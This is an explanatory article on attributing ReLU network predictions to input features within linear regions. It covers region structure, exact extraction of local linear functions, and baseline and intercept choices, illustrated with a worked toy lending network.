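# Attributing neural network predictions to input features within linear regions

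## What a linear region of a small neural network is

Feature attribution splits a model's prediction into parts and assigns each part to one of the inputs. For example, a bank that turns down a loan may want to know how much of the applicant's score came from income and how much from debt. General-purpose tools such as LIME and SHAP estimate the split by altering the inputs and recording how the output changes. Networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs) allow a more direct method because they compute piecewise linear functions. The space of possible inputs divides into regions, and inside each region the output is a linear formula in the features, which anyone who has the network's weights can write down. The LessWrong post *neural network polytopes colab notebook* also calls this picture the polytope theory or the spline theory of deep learning.

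Attribution is easiest to read when each input has its own meaning, as in tabular data, which is arranged in rows and named columns, with, for example, one loan applicant per row. *Mechanistic Interpretability of ReLU Neural Networks Through Piecewise-Affine Mapping* (Barua, Ahmed and Begum, 2026) used, among other data sets, a diabetes survey of 253,680 rows, with columns for body-mass index, smoking and high blood pressure. *Unwrapping The Black Box of Deep ReLU Networks* (Sudjianto, Knauth and colleagues, 2020) applied the same idea to credit risk in home lending. Because columns come in different units, analysts often standardise them by subtracting each column's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. A standardised income of 0 is then the average income in the data, and 1 is one standard deviation above it.

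### From a table row to a probability

A feed-forward network passes a row through a series of layers, with no loops. Each unit in a hidden layer (a layer between input and output) multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights and adds a constant, the bias. For a first-layer unit and d features the result is

z = w1·x1 + w2·x2 + … + wd·xd + b

The ReLU then returns max(0, z). The unit is on if z is positive, in which case z goes through unchanged, and off if z is negative, in which case the unit returns 0. Training sets the weights and biases, which then stay fixed.

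The output layer computes one more weighted sum, without a ReLU. In a yes-or-no problem, this sum is the logit, a raw score f that can be any number, and the formula p = 1/(1 + e^(−f)) converts it to a probability. (With several classes, there is one raw score per class, and the softmax function converts the scores to probabilities.) The logit is piecewise linear, but the probability is a curved function of the logit. Increasing the logit from 0 to 1 raises the probability from 50% to 73%, while an increase from 2 to 3 raises it only from 88% to 95%.

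*Clustering-Based Interpretation of Deep ReLU Network* (2021) describes additive attribution as redistributing the predicted value over the input features. Each feature gets one number, and these numbers, often with a constant that belongs to no feature, add up to the prediction. The obvious way to do this for a linear model is to multiply each coefficient by the feature's value. A ReLU network isn't linear as a whole, but it is linear within each region, so the same method applies there.

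### A lending network with two hidden units

Take an invented network that scores loan applicants on standardised income x1 and standardised debt x2. It has one hidden layer of two units and one output, the repayment logit f:

h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2)

h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)

f = 2·h1 − h2 + 0.5

Unit h1 is on when income is higher than debt, both measured in standard deviations, and it raises the score. Unit h2 is on when income plus debt exceeds 1, and it lowers the score.

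An input's activation pattern is the list of which hidden units are on and which are off. A linear region is the set of all inputs that share one activation pattern. With income on the horizontal axis and debt on the vertical axis, h1 switches between on and off along the line x2 = x1, and h2 does so along the line x2 = 1 − x1. The two lines cross at right angles at (0.5, 0.5) and divide the plane into four wedges, which open to the right, bottom, top and left.

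In the right-hand wedge both units are on, so both ReLUs let their sums through and

f = 2(x1 − x2) − (x1 + x2 − 1) + 0.5 = x1 − 3·x2 + 1.5

In the other regions, at least one unit returns 0, so its term drops out. The network therefore has four local linear functions, one per region, each with an income coefficient, a debt coefficient and an intercept.

| Units on | Wedge | Local linear function | Example applicant (x1, x2) | Logit | Probability of repayment |
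|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| h1 and h2 | right: high income | (1, −3, 1.5) | (2, 0.5) | 2.0 | 88% |
| only h1 | bottom: low debt | (2, −2, 0.5) | (0, −1) | 2.5 | 92% |
| only h2 | top: high debt | (−1, −1, 1.5) | (0, 2) | −0.5 | 38% |
| neither | left: low income | (0, 0, 0.5) | (−1, 0) | 0.5 | 62% |

For the applicant at (2, 0.5), income contributes 2, debt −1.5 and the intercept 1.5, for a logit of 2. Applicants in other wedges get different formulas. The debt coefficient ranges from −3 to 0 across the wedges, and in the high-debt wedge the income coefficient is negative, so a raise would lower the applicant's score. In the low-income wedge neither feature affects the prediction, so every applicant gets 62%.

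The logit is continuous across a boundary because a unit that is about to switch has z = 0 and contributes nothing. The formulas on the two sides therefore give the same value there, though their coefficients differ. The average applicant, at (0, 0), sits exactly on the rising diagonal, where the low-debt and low-income formulas both give 0.5 but the debt coefficient is −2 in one and 0 in the other. Which formula applies to this applicant is a matter of convention. Barua and colleagues count a unit at exactly zero as off, which would put the applicant in the low-income wedge, while Sudjianto and colleagues count it as on, which would put them in the low-debt wedge.

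### Why each region is a convex polytope

Each unit in the first hidden layer contributes one condition to a region, either z > 0 or z ≤ 0, where z is a linear expression in the features. Each condition selects a half-space, which is everything on one side of a line with two features, a plane with three, or a hyperplane with more. A region is the overlap of these half-spaces. The overlap is convex, meaning that the line segment between any two of its points stays inside it, because a linear inequality that holds at both ends of a segment holds all along it. So if two applicants share an activation pattern, every applicant on the line segment between them shares it too, and the same coefficients apply to all of them.

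A shape with flat sides like this is a polyhedron. Strictly speaking, only a bounded polyhedron is a polytope, and all four wedges of the lending network are unbounded, but papers on ReLU networks often call both kinds polytopes.

Regions also stay convex with a second hidden layer, though this is less obvious because a second-layer unit's inputs have already passed through a ReLU. *Deep ReLU Programming* (2020) works through a network very similar to the lending network. In that paper's network, the first-layer sums are x1 − x2 and x1 + x2, and one second-layer unit adds the two first-layer outputs and subtracts 1. Where both first-layer units are on, the new sum is 2·x1 − 1, so the second-layer unit switches between off and on at the vertical line x1 = 0.5. Where only one first-layer unit is on, the switch happens along a diagonal line. Where neither is on, the sum is −1 and the second-layer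 unit stays off. Its boundary is therefore a line with two bends, which cuts three of the four wedges in two and makes seven regions.

Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, call such boundaries bent hyperplanes and show that, except for exceptional choices of weights, they bend only where they meet the boundary of a unit in an earlier layer. Within any one region of the earlier layers, the boundary is flat. Each new layer therefore divides convex regions with flat cuts, so the resulting regions are also convex, however deep the network is.

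### Regions that exist and regions that data occupy

A network with m hidden units has 2^m conceivable on/off combinations, but no input produces many of them. *Locally linear attributes of ReLU neural networks* (Sattelberg, Cavalieri and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with two units, whose sums are x + y + 1 and x + y. Whenever x + y is positive, x + y + 1 is too, so no input turns on the second unit without the first, and the network has three regions instead of four. In *Regional, Lattice and Logical Representations of Neural Networks*, Preto and Finger (2025) built an algorithm that goes through the combinations layer by layer, and much of their work to speed it up goes into detecting early which combinations no input can produce.

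A network with n features and a single hidden layer of m units has C(m,0) + C(m,1) + … + C(m,n) regions if the boundaries are in general position, where C(m,k) is the number of ways to choose k units out of m. With two features, general position means that no two boundaries are parallel and no three pass through one point. Two units and two features give 1 + 2 + 1 = 4 regions, as in the lending network. Twenty units and two features give 211 regions, out of 1,048,576 on/off combinations of the units.

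Regions are harder to count in deeper networks, but still not every combination of active and inactive units occurs. Sudjianto and colleagues constructed a network with two features, two units in the first hidden layer and four in the second, which has 22 regions out of 64 combinations. For deep networks in general, Hanin and Rolnick prove that, under fairly mild assumptions on the weights, the average number of regions in a given volume of input space grows at most like the number of units raised to the power of the number of features, regardless of depth. This bound is far below the theoretical maximum when units greatly outnumber features, but it is not very informative for a small network with many features. They also found that the number of regions changed little during training.

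A region can also exist without containing any data. A region is occupied if it holds at least one row of the data set in question. Suppose that in some lender's records every applicant's standardised debt is the negative of their standardised income, so high earners owe little. Then x1 + x2 = 0 in every row, h2 never switches on, and the data occupy only the low-debt and low-income wedges. The right and top wedges still exist, so the network would still score a high earner with large debts, but it would use coefficients that can't be tested on any row in those records.

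Sattelberg and colleagues explain that a region may be empty because it lies outside the range of the data, or because it lies within that range but is too small to contain a data point. A data set also can't occupy more regions than it has rows. The largest network that Barua and colleagues set up for their tabular data has 28 hidden units and so about 268 million combinations. Even if each of the 253,680 rows of the diabetes survey fell into a different region, the data would reach fewer than one combination in a thousand. Sudjianto and colleagues note that, in practice, training data produce far fewer patterns than a network could express.

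### Six definitions, and a count that nobody can do quickly

Not all researchers define linear regions by activation pattern. Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, found six non-equivalent definitions in the literature and a few published errors caused by confusing them. They illustrate the difference with a network of six hidden units that computes max(−y, min(0, −x)).

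| Definition | What counts as one region | Regions in the six-unit example |
|---|---|---|
| Activation region | all inputs with the same activation pattern | 7 |
| Proper activation region | the same, leaving out regions with no area or volume | 5 |
| Convex region | a convex piece with one linear formula, using as few pieces as possible | 4 |
| Open connected region | a largest open, connected set with one linear formula | 3 |
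| Closed connected region | a largest closed, connected set with one linear formula | 3 |
| Affine region | a largest set with one linear formula, connected or not | 3 |

For any network, the counts never increase down the table. Activation regions and proper activation regions depend on the network's units, while the other four kinds depend only on the function that the network computes. Hanin and Rolnick had already criticized the literature for conflating activation regions with regions of the function, which need not be convex. The two differ when, for example, every unit in a layer is off. The output is then constant regardless of which units in other layers are on, so many activation patterns share one formula.

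All six counts give four regions for the lending network, but the choice of definition still matters. For an applicant at (2, 1), both units are on and the logit is 2 − 3 + 1.5 = 0.5, which equals the constant score of the low-income wedge. The logit is also 0.5 everywhere on the ray from the crossing point (0.5, 0.5) through (2, 1). Under the closed connected definition, this ray belongs to the flat low-income region as well as to its own, so the applicant has two possible sets of coefficients, (1, −3) and (0, 0). Only (1, −3) describes how the logit changes when income or debt changes a little. Defining regions by activation pattern avoids this ambiguity, which is a good reason to prefer it for attribution. At worst, it splits a region in two where the formula is the same on both sides, which doesn't harm an explanation.

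Counting regions is hard under every definition. Stargalla and colleagues prove that finding the exact number is #P-hard even for networks with one hidden layer. #P is the class of problems that involve counting solutions, and no known algorithm solves its hardest problems in time polynomial in the problem's size. The proof starts with a set of hyperplanes through the origin and assigns a ReLU unit to each. The resulting network has exactly as many regions as the hyperplanes cut the space into, and Linial had earlier shown that counting those pieces is #P-complete. The binomial formula doesn't avoid this difficulty because it assumes the hyperplanes are in general position, and in the hard cases they aren't.

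Even deciding whether a network with two hidden layers has more than one region is NP-hard under the four definitions that depend only on the function. The proof turns a logical formula into a network whose output is zero everywhere unless some assignment of true and false satisfies the formula, so deciding whether the network has a second region also decides whether the formula can be satisfied.

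This hardness does not prevent us from explaining a single prediction, because it concerns the whole collection of regions and each applicant lies in only one. Running the network once on an applicant's row shows which units are on, and a few matrix multiplications then give the coefficients and the intercept. Barua and colleagues compute them this way for each input. They contrast their method with earlier tools, OpenBox and TropEx, which try to extract every linear piece and scale poorly to larger networks. Claims about all the rows of a data set are also feasible, with one run per row. The hard problem arises only for claims about every region of the network, including regions that have never contained an applicant.

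## Extracting the linear function that applies to one input

A program can extract the linear function for one applicant exactly because, for any particular input, a ReLU only multiplies the number it receives by 1 or by 0. Once the network has run, all of these multipliers are known numbers. What remains is a chain of weighted sums, and a weighted sum of weighted sums is itself a weighted sum. The steps are:

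1. Compute the first layer's sums, z = W1·x + b1, where the matrix W1 has one row of weights per unit and the vector b1 holds the biases.
2. Write down the layer's mask, with a 1 for each unit whose sum is positive and a 0 for every other unit. Put the mask on the diagonal of a square matrix M1 that has zeros everywhere else.
3. Multiply M1 by z. This gives exactly the numbers that the ReLUs return, and the next layer takes them as its input.
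4. Do the same for each further hidden layer, then multiply all the weight matrices together with the masks between them.

For a network with two hidden layers, Barua and colleagues write out the coefficients A and the intercept D, which in this notation are

A = W3·M2·W2·M1·W1

D = b3 + W3·M2·b2 + W3·M2·W2·M1·b1

The formula for A adds up the products of the weights along each path from a feature to the output. A path that passes through an off unit contributes nothing. The formula for D does the same for paths that start at a bias, so the intercept usually differs from the output unit's own bias.

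The lending network has only one hidden layer, so the formulas shorten to A = W2·M1·W1 and D = b2 + W2·M1·b1. The rows of W1 are (1, −1) and (1, 1), b1 is (0, −1), W2 is (2, −1) and b2 is 0.5. For the applicant at (2, 0.5) both hidden sums are 1.5, so both units are on and the mask changes nothing:

A = 2·(1, −1) − 1·(1, 1) = (1, −3)

D = 0.5 + 2·0 − 1·(−1) = 1.5

f = 1·2 − 3·0.5 + 1.5 = 2.0

Running the network directly gives the same logit, 2·1.5 − 1.5 + 0.5 = 2.0. For the applicant at (0, −1), the hidden sums are 1 and −2. The second mask entry is therefore 0, which removes the second unit's terms and gives A = (2, −2) and D = 0.5.

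We can try the longer formula on the same applicant by adding a second hidden layer that leaves the output unchanged. Let t = 2·h1 − h2 + 0.5 be the old logit. The new layer has the units ReLU(t) and ReLU(−t), and the output is ReLU(t) − ReLU(−t), which always equals t. The rows of W2 are now (2, −1) and (−2, 1), b2 is (0.5, −0.5), W3 is (1, −1) and b3 is 0. At (2, 0.5), t is 2, so only the first new unit is on and W3·M2 is (1, 0). Multiplying by W2 gives the old output weights, (2, −1), and the rest of the calculation gives A = (1, −3) and D = 0 + 0.5 + 1 = 1.5, as before.

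### The gradient, and inputs on a boundary

Away from boundaries, a small change to the input doesn't switch any unit, so f = A·x + D holds at x and at every point close to it. The gradient of a function is the list of its slopes, one per feature, so the gradient of A·x + D is A. Deep-learning libraries compute gradients automatically, so a programmer can get A from the gradient of the logit, without using the masks, and then compute the intercept as D = f − A·x. For the applicant at (2, 0.5), D = 2.0 − (2 − 1.5) = 1.5. With several classes, each class has its own gradient, which is one row of A.

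A has to be the gradient of the logit. The gradient of the probability is A multiplied by p(1 − p), which is about (0.10, −0.31) for this applicant. These numbers do not reproduce the network's output at any other point in the region.

The gradient may not exist on a boundary. For the average applicant at (0, 0), the logit rises with slope 2 if income increases slightly and stays flat if income decreases slightly. Monke, Fresz and colleagues (2025), in *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees*, assume that no input of interest lies at such a point. They justify this with Rademacher's theorem, which implies that a function with bounded slopes has a gradient almost everywhere. PyTorch still returns a value at these points because it takes the slope of a ReLU at zero to be 0. This matches the convention of Barua and colleagues that a unit at exactly zero is off.

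Either convention can give the wrong coefficients. In the version of the lending network with two hidden layers, an applicant at (3, 1.5) has a logit of exactly 0, and both second-layer sums are also 0. The formulas give A = (0, 0) and D = 0 if a unit at zero counts as off, and A = (2, −6) and D = 3 if it counts as on. Both results reproduce the logit of 0, but the network's true slopes at this point are (1, −3), because the extra layer did not change the function. The mask found here occurs only along the line where the logit is 0, and many different formulas are correct on a line, so a formula can match the output at an input and still have the wrong coefficients there.

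A hidden sum of exactly zero should be very rare in a trained network, because the weights are seldom round numbers, and it is easy to detect. If any hidden sum is zero, or so close to zero that rounding could change its sign, the program can compute the linear function on both sides of the boundary and report both.

### OpenBox, Aletheia and Re3

Chu, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks*, derived the closed form for a fixed input and called their method OpenBox. They use the coefficients in each row of A to show which features count for or against one class. To describe the whole network, their algorithm finds the activation pattern of each training example. If the pattern is new, the algorithm computes the linear function and stores it with the inequalities that bound the region.

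Finding the inequalities takes little extra computation, because the chain of multiplications that gives the output also produces the coefficients of every hidden sum. OpenBox uses the inequalities to explain why an input belongs to its region. For the applicant at (2, 0.5), the conditions are that income exceeds debt and that income plus debt exceeds 1. In larger networks, some conditions are redundant because others imply them, and OpenBox removes these.

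Chu and colleagues compared the predictions of OpenBox and LIME with the network's own on pairs of clothing types from the Fashion-MNIST image collection. They sampled 600 test images for each pair because LIME was too slow to process all the test images within 24 hours. OpenBox reproduced the network's predictions on every image. LIME's approximations were slightly off for ankle boots versus bags and far off for coats versus pullovers, and some of its predicted probabilities fell outside the range from 0 to 1. OpenBox's exact match confirms only that the algebra and the code are right, because OpenBox performs the network's own calculation in a different order.

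Two years later, Sudjianto and colleagues published the same loop over training rows as part of a Python package called Aletheia. They cite OpenBox as earlier work that used activation patterns. Their "unwrapper" returns one local linear function for each occupied region, along with the rows in that region. It handles numerical outcomes, such as house prices, as well as classes. They distinguish the patterns that occur in the training data from those in the test data. The two sets overlap but are not identical, so a new applicant may need a function that the unwrapper has not stored.

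Re3 (ReLU Region Reasoning), the method Barua and colleagues published in 2026, runs the calculation for each row it explains. One routine finds the masks and multiplies out A and D, a second turns them into feature contributions, and a third groups the rows by region and collects statistics on each group. The code uses NumPy and PyTorch.

OpenBox can extract the function for one input without enumerating all the linear regions, so Barua and colleagues are mistaken when they argue that Re3 needs much less computation than OpenBox, which they list as computationally demanding because of "full enumeration". In section 4.2 of their paper, Chu and colleagues derive the function from the input's activation pattern alone. In the next section they write that the whole set of functions need not be computed at once, and that a user can add a function when a new input requires it. In one of their experiments,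 a network with 22 hidden units had about 4.2 million conceivable patterns, and they report 266.

The misreading may come from another claim in the OpenBox paper, that a network is equivalent to its complete set of local linear classifiers. This is mathematically true, but the algorithm never builds the complete set. Exact extraction for single rows was therefore already possible and computationally practical before Re3, which contributes a single tool for extraction, feature contributions and region statistics.

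### What extraction costs

By Chu and colleagues' count, finding the activation pattern takes one multiplication for each weight between the input and the last hidden layer. Extracting the function then takes d + 1 multiplications for each weight after the first hidden layer, where d is the number of features and the extra 1 is for the intercept. In the lending network, finding the pattern takes 4 multiplications and extracting the function takes 6.

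The largest network that Barua and colleagues used on their diabetes survey has 16 features, hidden layers of 16, 8 and 4 units, and two classes. By the same count, finding one respondent's pattern takes 416 multiplications and computing the function takes 2,856. Treating all 253,680 respondents separately would take about 830 million multiplications, a modest amount of work for a laptop. When many respondents share a region, storing each function the first time it is computed avoids most of this work, because finding a pattern takes far fewer multiplications than computing a function. In the worst case every respondent has a different pattern, and for fixed hidden layers the total number of multiplications grows in proportion to the number of respondents times the number of features.

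Barua and colleagues state that the computation Re3 requires is proportional to L·h·d. If these letters stand for the number of layers, the units per layer and the number of features, this estimate is too low for wide networks, because just passing one row from one layer of h units to another takes h² multiplications, and h may be far larger than d. Each row still requires little computation, so the practical conclusion still holds.

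A complete set of extracted functions can take up much more space than the network. Sudjianto and colleagues trained a network with four hidden layers of 40 units on a credit data set from the scoring company FICO, with 9,871 rows and 35 columns. The roughly 7,900 training rows produced 7,423 different linear functions. The formula for any one borrower in the data is exact and short, with 35 coefficients and an intercept, but the full set contains 267,228 numbers, more than forty times the network's 6,401 weights and biases.

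### RENTT turns the network into a decision tree

A decision tree applies a series of tests to an input, and the leaf at the end of the resulting branch gives the prediction. Monke and colleagues convert a network into an equivalent tree with an algorithm called RENTT (Runtime Efficient Network to Tree Transformation). Each level of the tree tests whether one hidden unit is on. Once the first-layer tests have fixed that layer's masks, the sum at each second-layer unit is a linear expression in the original features. Each leaf stores the A and D for one activation pattern.

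For the lending network, the tree first tests whether income exceeds debt, then whether income plus debt exceeds 1, and ends in four leaves. The version with a second hidden layer needs further tests that depend on the branch. The next test is whether x1 − 3·x2 + 1.5 is positive in the right-hand wedge, and whether x1 + x2 is below 1.5 in the top wedge. These tests combine columns, whereas ordinary decision trees test one column at a time (such as whether income is above 1), and with dozens of features a person can't easily read them.

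A full tree has a leaf for every on/off combination, so it doubles in width with each hidden unit. RENTT avoids this by first running the training rows through the network and creating only the branches they use. For the lender whose records always show debt as the negative of income, the tree would have two leaves instead of four, and no branch for a high earner with large debts. The tree is therefore equivalent to the network in regions that contain training data, and in other regions only after the program adds branches for them.

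Monke and colleagues compared RENTT with ECDT, an exact converter that Nguyen and colleagues published in 2020. They used three classification data sets (iris flowers, diabetes and car ratings) and a workstation with 96 GB of memory, and trained ten networks of each size. The trees matched the networks' outputs up to machine precision. Monke and colleagues fitted power laws to measurements from the larger networks they could convert to describe how resource use grows with the number of hidden units.

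| | RENTT | ECDT |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of run time with x hidden units | x^1.3 to x^1.5 | x^18.9 to x^19.0 |
| Growth of memory with x hidden units | x^1.7 to x^1.9 | x^8.6 to x^8.7 |
| Extrapolated run time at 10,000 units | about 3 to 30 minutes | about 6 × 10^49 years |
| Extrapolated memory at 10,000 units | 31 to 630 GB | at least 2 × 10^23 GB |

Doubling the number of hidden units thus multiplies RENTT's run time by less than 3 and ECDT's by about half a million. The advantage over ECDT is convincing, but the figures for 10,000 units are extrapolated from the fitted lines, far beyond the networks that ECDT could handle. The upper memory estimate for RENTT is also more than six times the workstation's memory.

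The experiments also vary only the size of the network. RENTT's tree can't have more leaves than training rows, and the iris data set has 150 rows, so the small data set may explain much of the good scaling. A network trained on data from hundreds of thousands of borrowers could produce a far bigger tree. Monke and colleagues warn that RENTT may still have problems with more complex networks and data, such as images.

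Explaining the prediction for a single applicant doesn't require converting the network to a tree, because masking and multiplying directly give the same coefficients and intercept that the leaf holds. The tree does put the region's conditions in a fixed order and store the functions in a structure that a program can search. Monke and colleagues use the tree mainly as a basis for computing feature importance.

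### Other activations and layers

Chu and colleagues derived exact extraction for any activation function made of finitely many straight pieces, not just the ReLU. For each unit, the program records which piece the input falls on, puts that piece's slope on the diagonal in place of the ReLU's 1 or 0, and adds the piece's constant, if any, to the intercept.

Leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative sums by a small slope instead of returning 0, is the simplest example. If the lending network used leaky ReLUs with a slope of 0.1, both sums would still be negative for the applicant at (−1, 0) in the low-income wedge, so the diagonal would be (0.1, 0.1). The formulas give A = (0.1, −0.3) and D = 0.6. The logit happens to be 0.5, as before, but it now varies slightly with income and debt instead of being constant across the wedge, as it was with ordinary ReLUs.

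| Component | What takes its place for one input | Exact? |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 1 or 0 for each unit | yes |
| Leaky ReLU | 1 or a small fixed slope for each unit | yes |
| Maxout (returns the largest of several weighted sums) | whichever sum was largest | yes |
| Convolution | one large weight matrix with many repeated entries and zeros | yes |
| Max pooling | a matrix that picks out the largest value in each window | yes |
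| Recurrent layer with ReLU units | a separate mask for each time step | yes |
| Sigmoid or tanh in a hidden layer | an approximation by straight pieces | no |
| Sigmoid or softmax at the output | nothing, since it acts on the finished logits | yes for the logits |

Monke and colleagues derive the matrices for convolution, max pooling and recurrent layers. The conversion is exact, but these layers can make the tree much deeper. A max-pooling window of four values needs up to six pairwise comparisons to rank them, and a recurrent layer needs a question for every unit at every time step. For image networks, Barua and colleagues treat the convolutional layers as fixed preprocessing and apply Re3 only to the layers after them, so its coefficients belong to 128 intermediate features instead of to pixels. The formula is exact in those features, but most of them can't be interpreted directly.

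Sigmoid and tanh units curve everywhere, so a hidden layer of them has no regions where a single linear function applies. At each input, the gradient still gives a linear function that matches the network there, but the two generally begin to differ as soon as any feature changes. Monke and colleagues suggest replacing the curve with short straight pieces, although a closer approximation needs more pieces, which increases the number of possible branches. A transformer's attention layers multiply together quantities that all depend on the input. The transformer is therefore not piecewise linear, even if all its other units are ReLUs, and masking can't reduce it to an exact A and D.

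## Turning the linear function into feature contributions

Once the coefficients and intercept are known, there are three common ways to give each feature a number. People call all three "feature importance", but which feature matters most for a single applicant can depend on the method. The values below are for the applicant at (2, 0.5), where the coefficients are (1, −3) and the intercept is 1.5.

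| Quantity | Income | Debt | What the numbers add up to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient | 1 | −3 | nothing useful |
| Coefficient times value | +2 | −1.5 | the logit of 2.0, once the intercept of 1.5 is added |
| Coefficient times difference from an applicant at (1.5, 0.5) | +0.5 | 0 | the 0.5 by which the two applicants' logits differ |

The coefficient measures sensitivity. If this applicant's debt falls by 0.1 standard deviations, the logit rises by 0.3. The coefficients are the same for everyone in the right-hand wedge, so they contain no information about how much this applicant earns or owes.

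Coefficient times value shows how the logit adds up, but it doesn't always give the effect of having that value instead of an average one. It does for debt's −1.5, because the point with average debt, (2, 0), lies in the same wedge and has a logit of 3.5. It doesn't for income, because subtracting income's 2 would leave a logit of 0, while an applicant at (0, 0.5) is in the low-income wedge and gets 0.5.

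In *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, Srinivas and Fleuret (2019) describe two notions of importance that correspond to these quantities. A feature is important in local attribution if changing it greatly affects the output, and in global attribution if it makes a large numerical contribution to the output. (Elsewhere, "global" usually refers to explanations of a whole model.) Srinivas and Fleuret note that in practice the two notions nearly always identify different features.

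### Comparing with a baseline in the same region

The last row of the table compares the applicant with a baseline, a reference input x′. If both inputs lie in one region, they share a formula, and subtracting one logit from the other cancels the intercept:

f(x) − f(x′) = (A·x + D) − (A·x′ + D) = A·(x − x′)

Each feature's contribution is therefore its coefficient times the difference between its values at the input and the baseline. The applicants at (1.5, 0.5) and (2, 0.5) have the same debt, so debt contributes 0 to the difference in their logits. If the baseline is in another region, the network computes a different linear function there, and this calculation no longer works.

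*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) defines every attribution relative to a baseline and suggests that most networks have a natural baseline where the prediction is neutral. For the lending network, a neutral prediction would be a logit of 0, or a 50% probability of repayment. With such a baseline, the contributions add up to the whole logit.

However, there are many neutral applicants. Compared with the one at (1.5, 1), income contributes +0.5 and debt +1.5. Compared with the one at (3, 1.5), income contributes −1 and debt +3. Both pairs add up to 2.0, and both are exact. Debt counts in the applicant's favour in both comparisons because this applicant owes less than either neutral applicant. Coefficient times value gave debt −1.5 because the applicant owes more than average. A contribution of +1.5 for debt is therefore incomplete as an explanation unless the baseline is also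 given.

The mean of the data rows in the applicant's region is another possible baseline. It also lies inside the region, because the region is convex. The contributions then show how the applicant differs from others whom the network scores with the same formula. This baseline doesn't help if the applicant is the only row in the region, since the mean is then the applicant's own row and every contribution is 0. Sudjianto and colleagues' credit network had nearly as many functions as training rows, so at least 6,900 of its regions held a single training row.

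### Changing units and moving the zero

Suppose average income is $50,000 with a standard deviation of $20,000, and average debt is $10,000 with a standard deviation of $8,000. The applicant at (2, 0.5) then earns $90,000 and owes $14,000. A network that takes dollars as inputs can compute the same logits if its first-layer weights and biases include the conversion to standardized values, but the explanation changes.

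| Quantity | Income | Debt | Intercept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient, standardised columns | 1 | −3 | 1.5 |
| Coefficient, dollar columns | 0.00005 | −0.000375 | 2.75 |
| Coefficient times value, standardised columns | +2 | −1.5 | +1.5 |
| Coefficient times value, dollar columns | +4.5 | −5.25 | +2.75 |
| Coefficient times difference from (1.5, 0.5), either way | +0.5 | 0 | cancels |

Standardising a column both rescales and centres it. Rescaling, say from dollars to thousands of dollars, changes the column's coefficient but not the product of coefficient and value, because the two changes cancel. Centring, which subtracts the column's mean, changes the product but not the coefficient, and the intercept changes to compensate. In this example, centring also changes which feature makes the larger contribution, from debt in dollars to income in standardised columns. Neither operation affects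 coefficient times difference, so that measure is the safest of the three when columns come in different units.

Multiplying each coefficient by its column's value also compares the input with a baseline, where every column is 0. With standardised data, that baseline is the average applicant, and with data in dollars, it is someone with no income and no debt. For yes-or-no columns, the coding determines which answer is 0. If a health survey codes smokers as 1 and non-smokers as 0, the smoking column contributes 0 for every non-smoker, however large its coefficient. Reversing the coding makes the contribution 0 for smokers instead.

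### The intercept and the average applicant

The intercept is the value of the region's formula where every column is 0, which with standardised data is the average applicant. It can differ from the network's logit for the average applicant if that applicant lies outside the region. For example, the applicant at (2, 0.5) is in the right-hand wedge, whose formula has an intercept of 1.5. The average applicant is outside that wedge, and the network's logit there is 0.5.

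The missing 1.0 comes from hidden unit h2, whose output weight is −1. At (0, 0) its sum is −1, so it is off and contributes nothing. The right-hand formula includes h2 as if it were on, which adds −1·(−1) = +1. An analyst who describes the intercept as "where the average customer starts" would therefore put the average customer's probability of repayment at 82% instead of 62%.

The intercept also depends on the features through the activation pattern, so it is constant only within a region. In the lending network, it is 1.5 wherever h2 is on and 0.5 wherever h2 is off, so its value shows whether income plus debt exceeds 1.

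Wang, Zhou and Bilmes (2019), in *Bias Also Matters*, measured how much information the intercepts carry in image classifiers. They extracted the linear function for each test image, then classified the image using only the coefficients times the pixel values or only the intercepts. The table gives test accuracy in percent.

| Data set | Trained without biases | Trained with biases | Same network, coefficient terms only | Same network, intercepts only |
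|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 87.0 | 90.9 | 71.5 | 62.2 |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 62.8 | 66.8 | 40.3 | 36.5 |
| Fashion-MNIST (10 classes) | 94.1 | 94.7 | 76.1 | 24.6 |

Random guessing would be right 10% of the time with 10 classes and 1% with 100, so the intercepts alone do far better than chance. An explanation that leaves them out can miss much of what decides the prediction. But the size of this effect varies a lot between data sets, and these are image networks, so the percentages are weak evidence about a small network for credit or health records.

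### Where to put the biases

A list with one number per feature has no room for the intercept. Srinivas and Fleuret turned this observation into an impossibility theorem about saliency maps, which assign one score to each feature. They ask for two properties:

- Weak dependence: within a linear region, the scores depend only on that region's coefficients and intercept, so they are the same for every input in it.
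- Completeness: someone who has the scores and the input can recover the network's output or, in a version with a baseline, the difference between the two outputs.

No saliency map has both properties for piecewise linear functions in general. A linear function of d features has d + 1 parameters, so some different functions must share the same d scores. For example, raising the lending network's output bias from 0.5 to 1.5 adds 1 to every applicant's logit but leaves all the coefficients unchanged.

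The conflict disappears if the network has no biases, or if the input and the baseline lie on the same linear piece, where the intercept cancels. The theorem is therefore not an objection to comparisons within one region. It also doesn't apply to an explanation that reports the intercept as an extra number.

Srinivas and Fleuret's own solution is the full-gradient, which keeps the scores for the features and adds one for each bias in the network. They prove that the output of a ReLU network is

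f(x) = (gradient for the inputs)·x + (gradient for the biases)·b

where b lists all the biases. In the lending network, the biases of h1, h2 and the output are 0, −1 and 0.5. At (2, 0.5) the logit's slopes with respect to them are 2, −1 and 1, so their terms are 0, +1 and +0.5, which add up to the intercept of 1.5. We can now see that two thirds of the intercept comes from the threshold in h2. The penalty for income plus debt starts only above 1, while the coefficients charge it from 0, and the +1 corrects for this.

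Batch normalisation, a layer that rescales hidden values using averages stored during training, adds more constants. Srinivas and Fleuret call these implicit biases and observe that in practical networks they are often much larger than the explicit ones. A program that collects only the parameters labelled "bias" would compute the wrong intercept.

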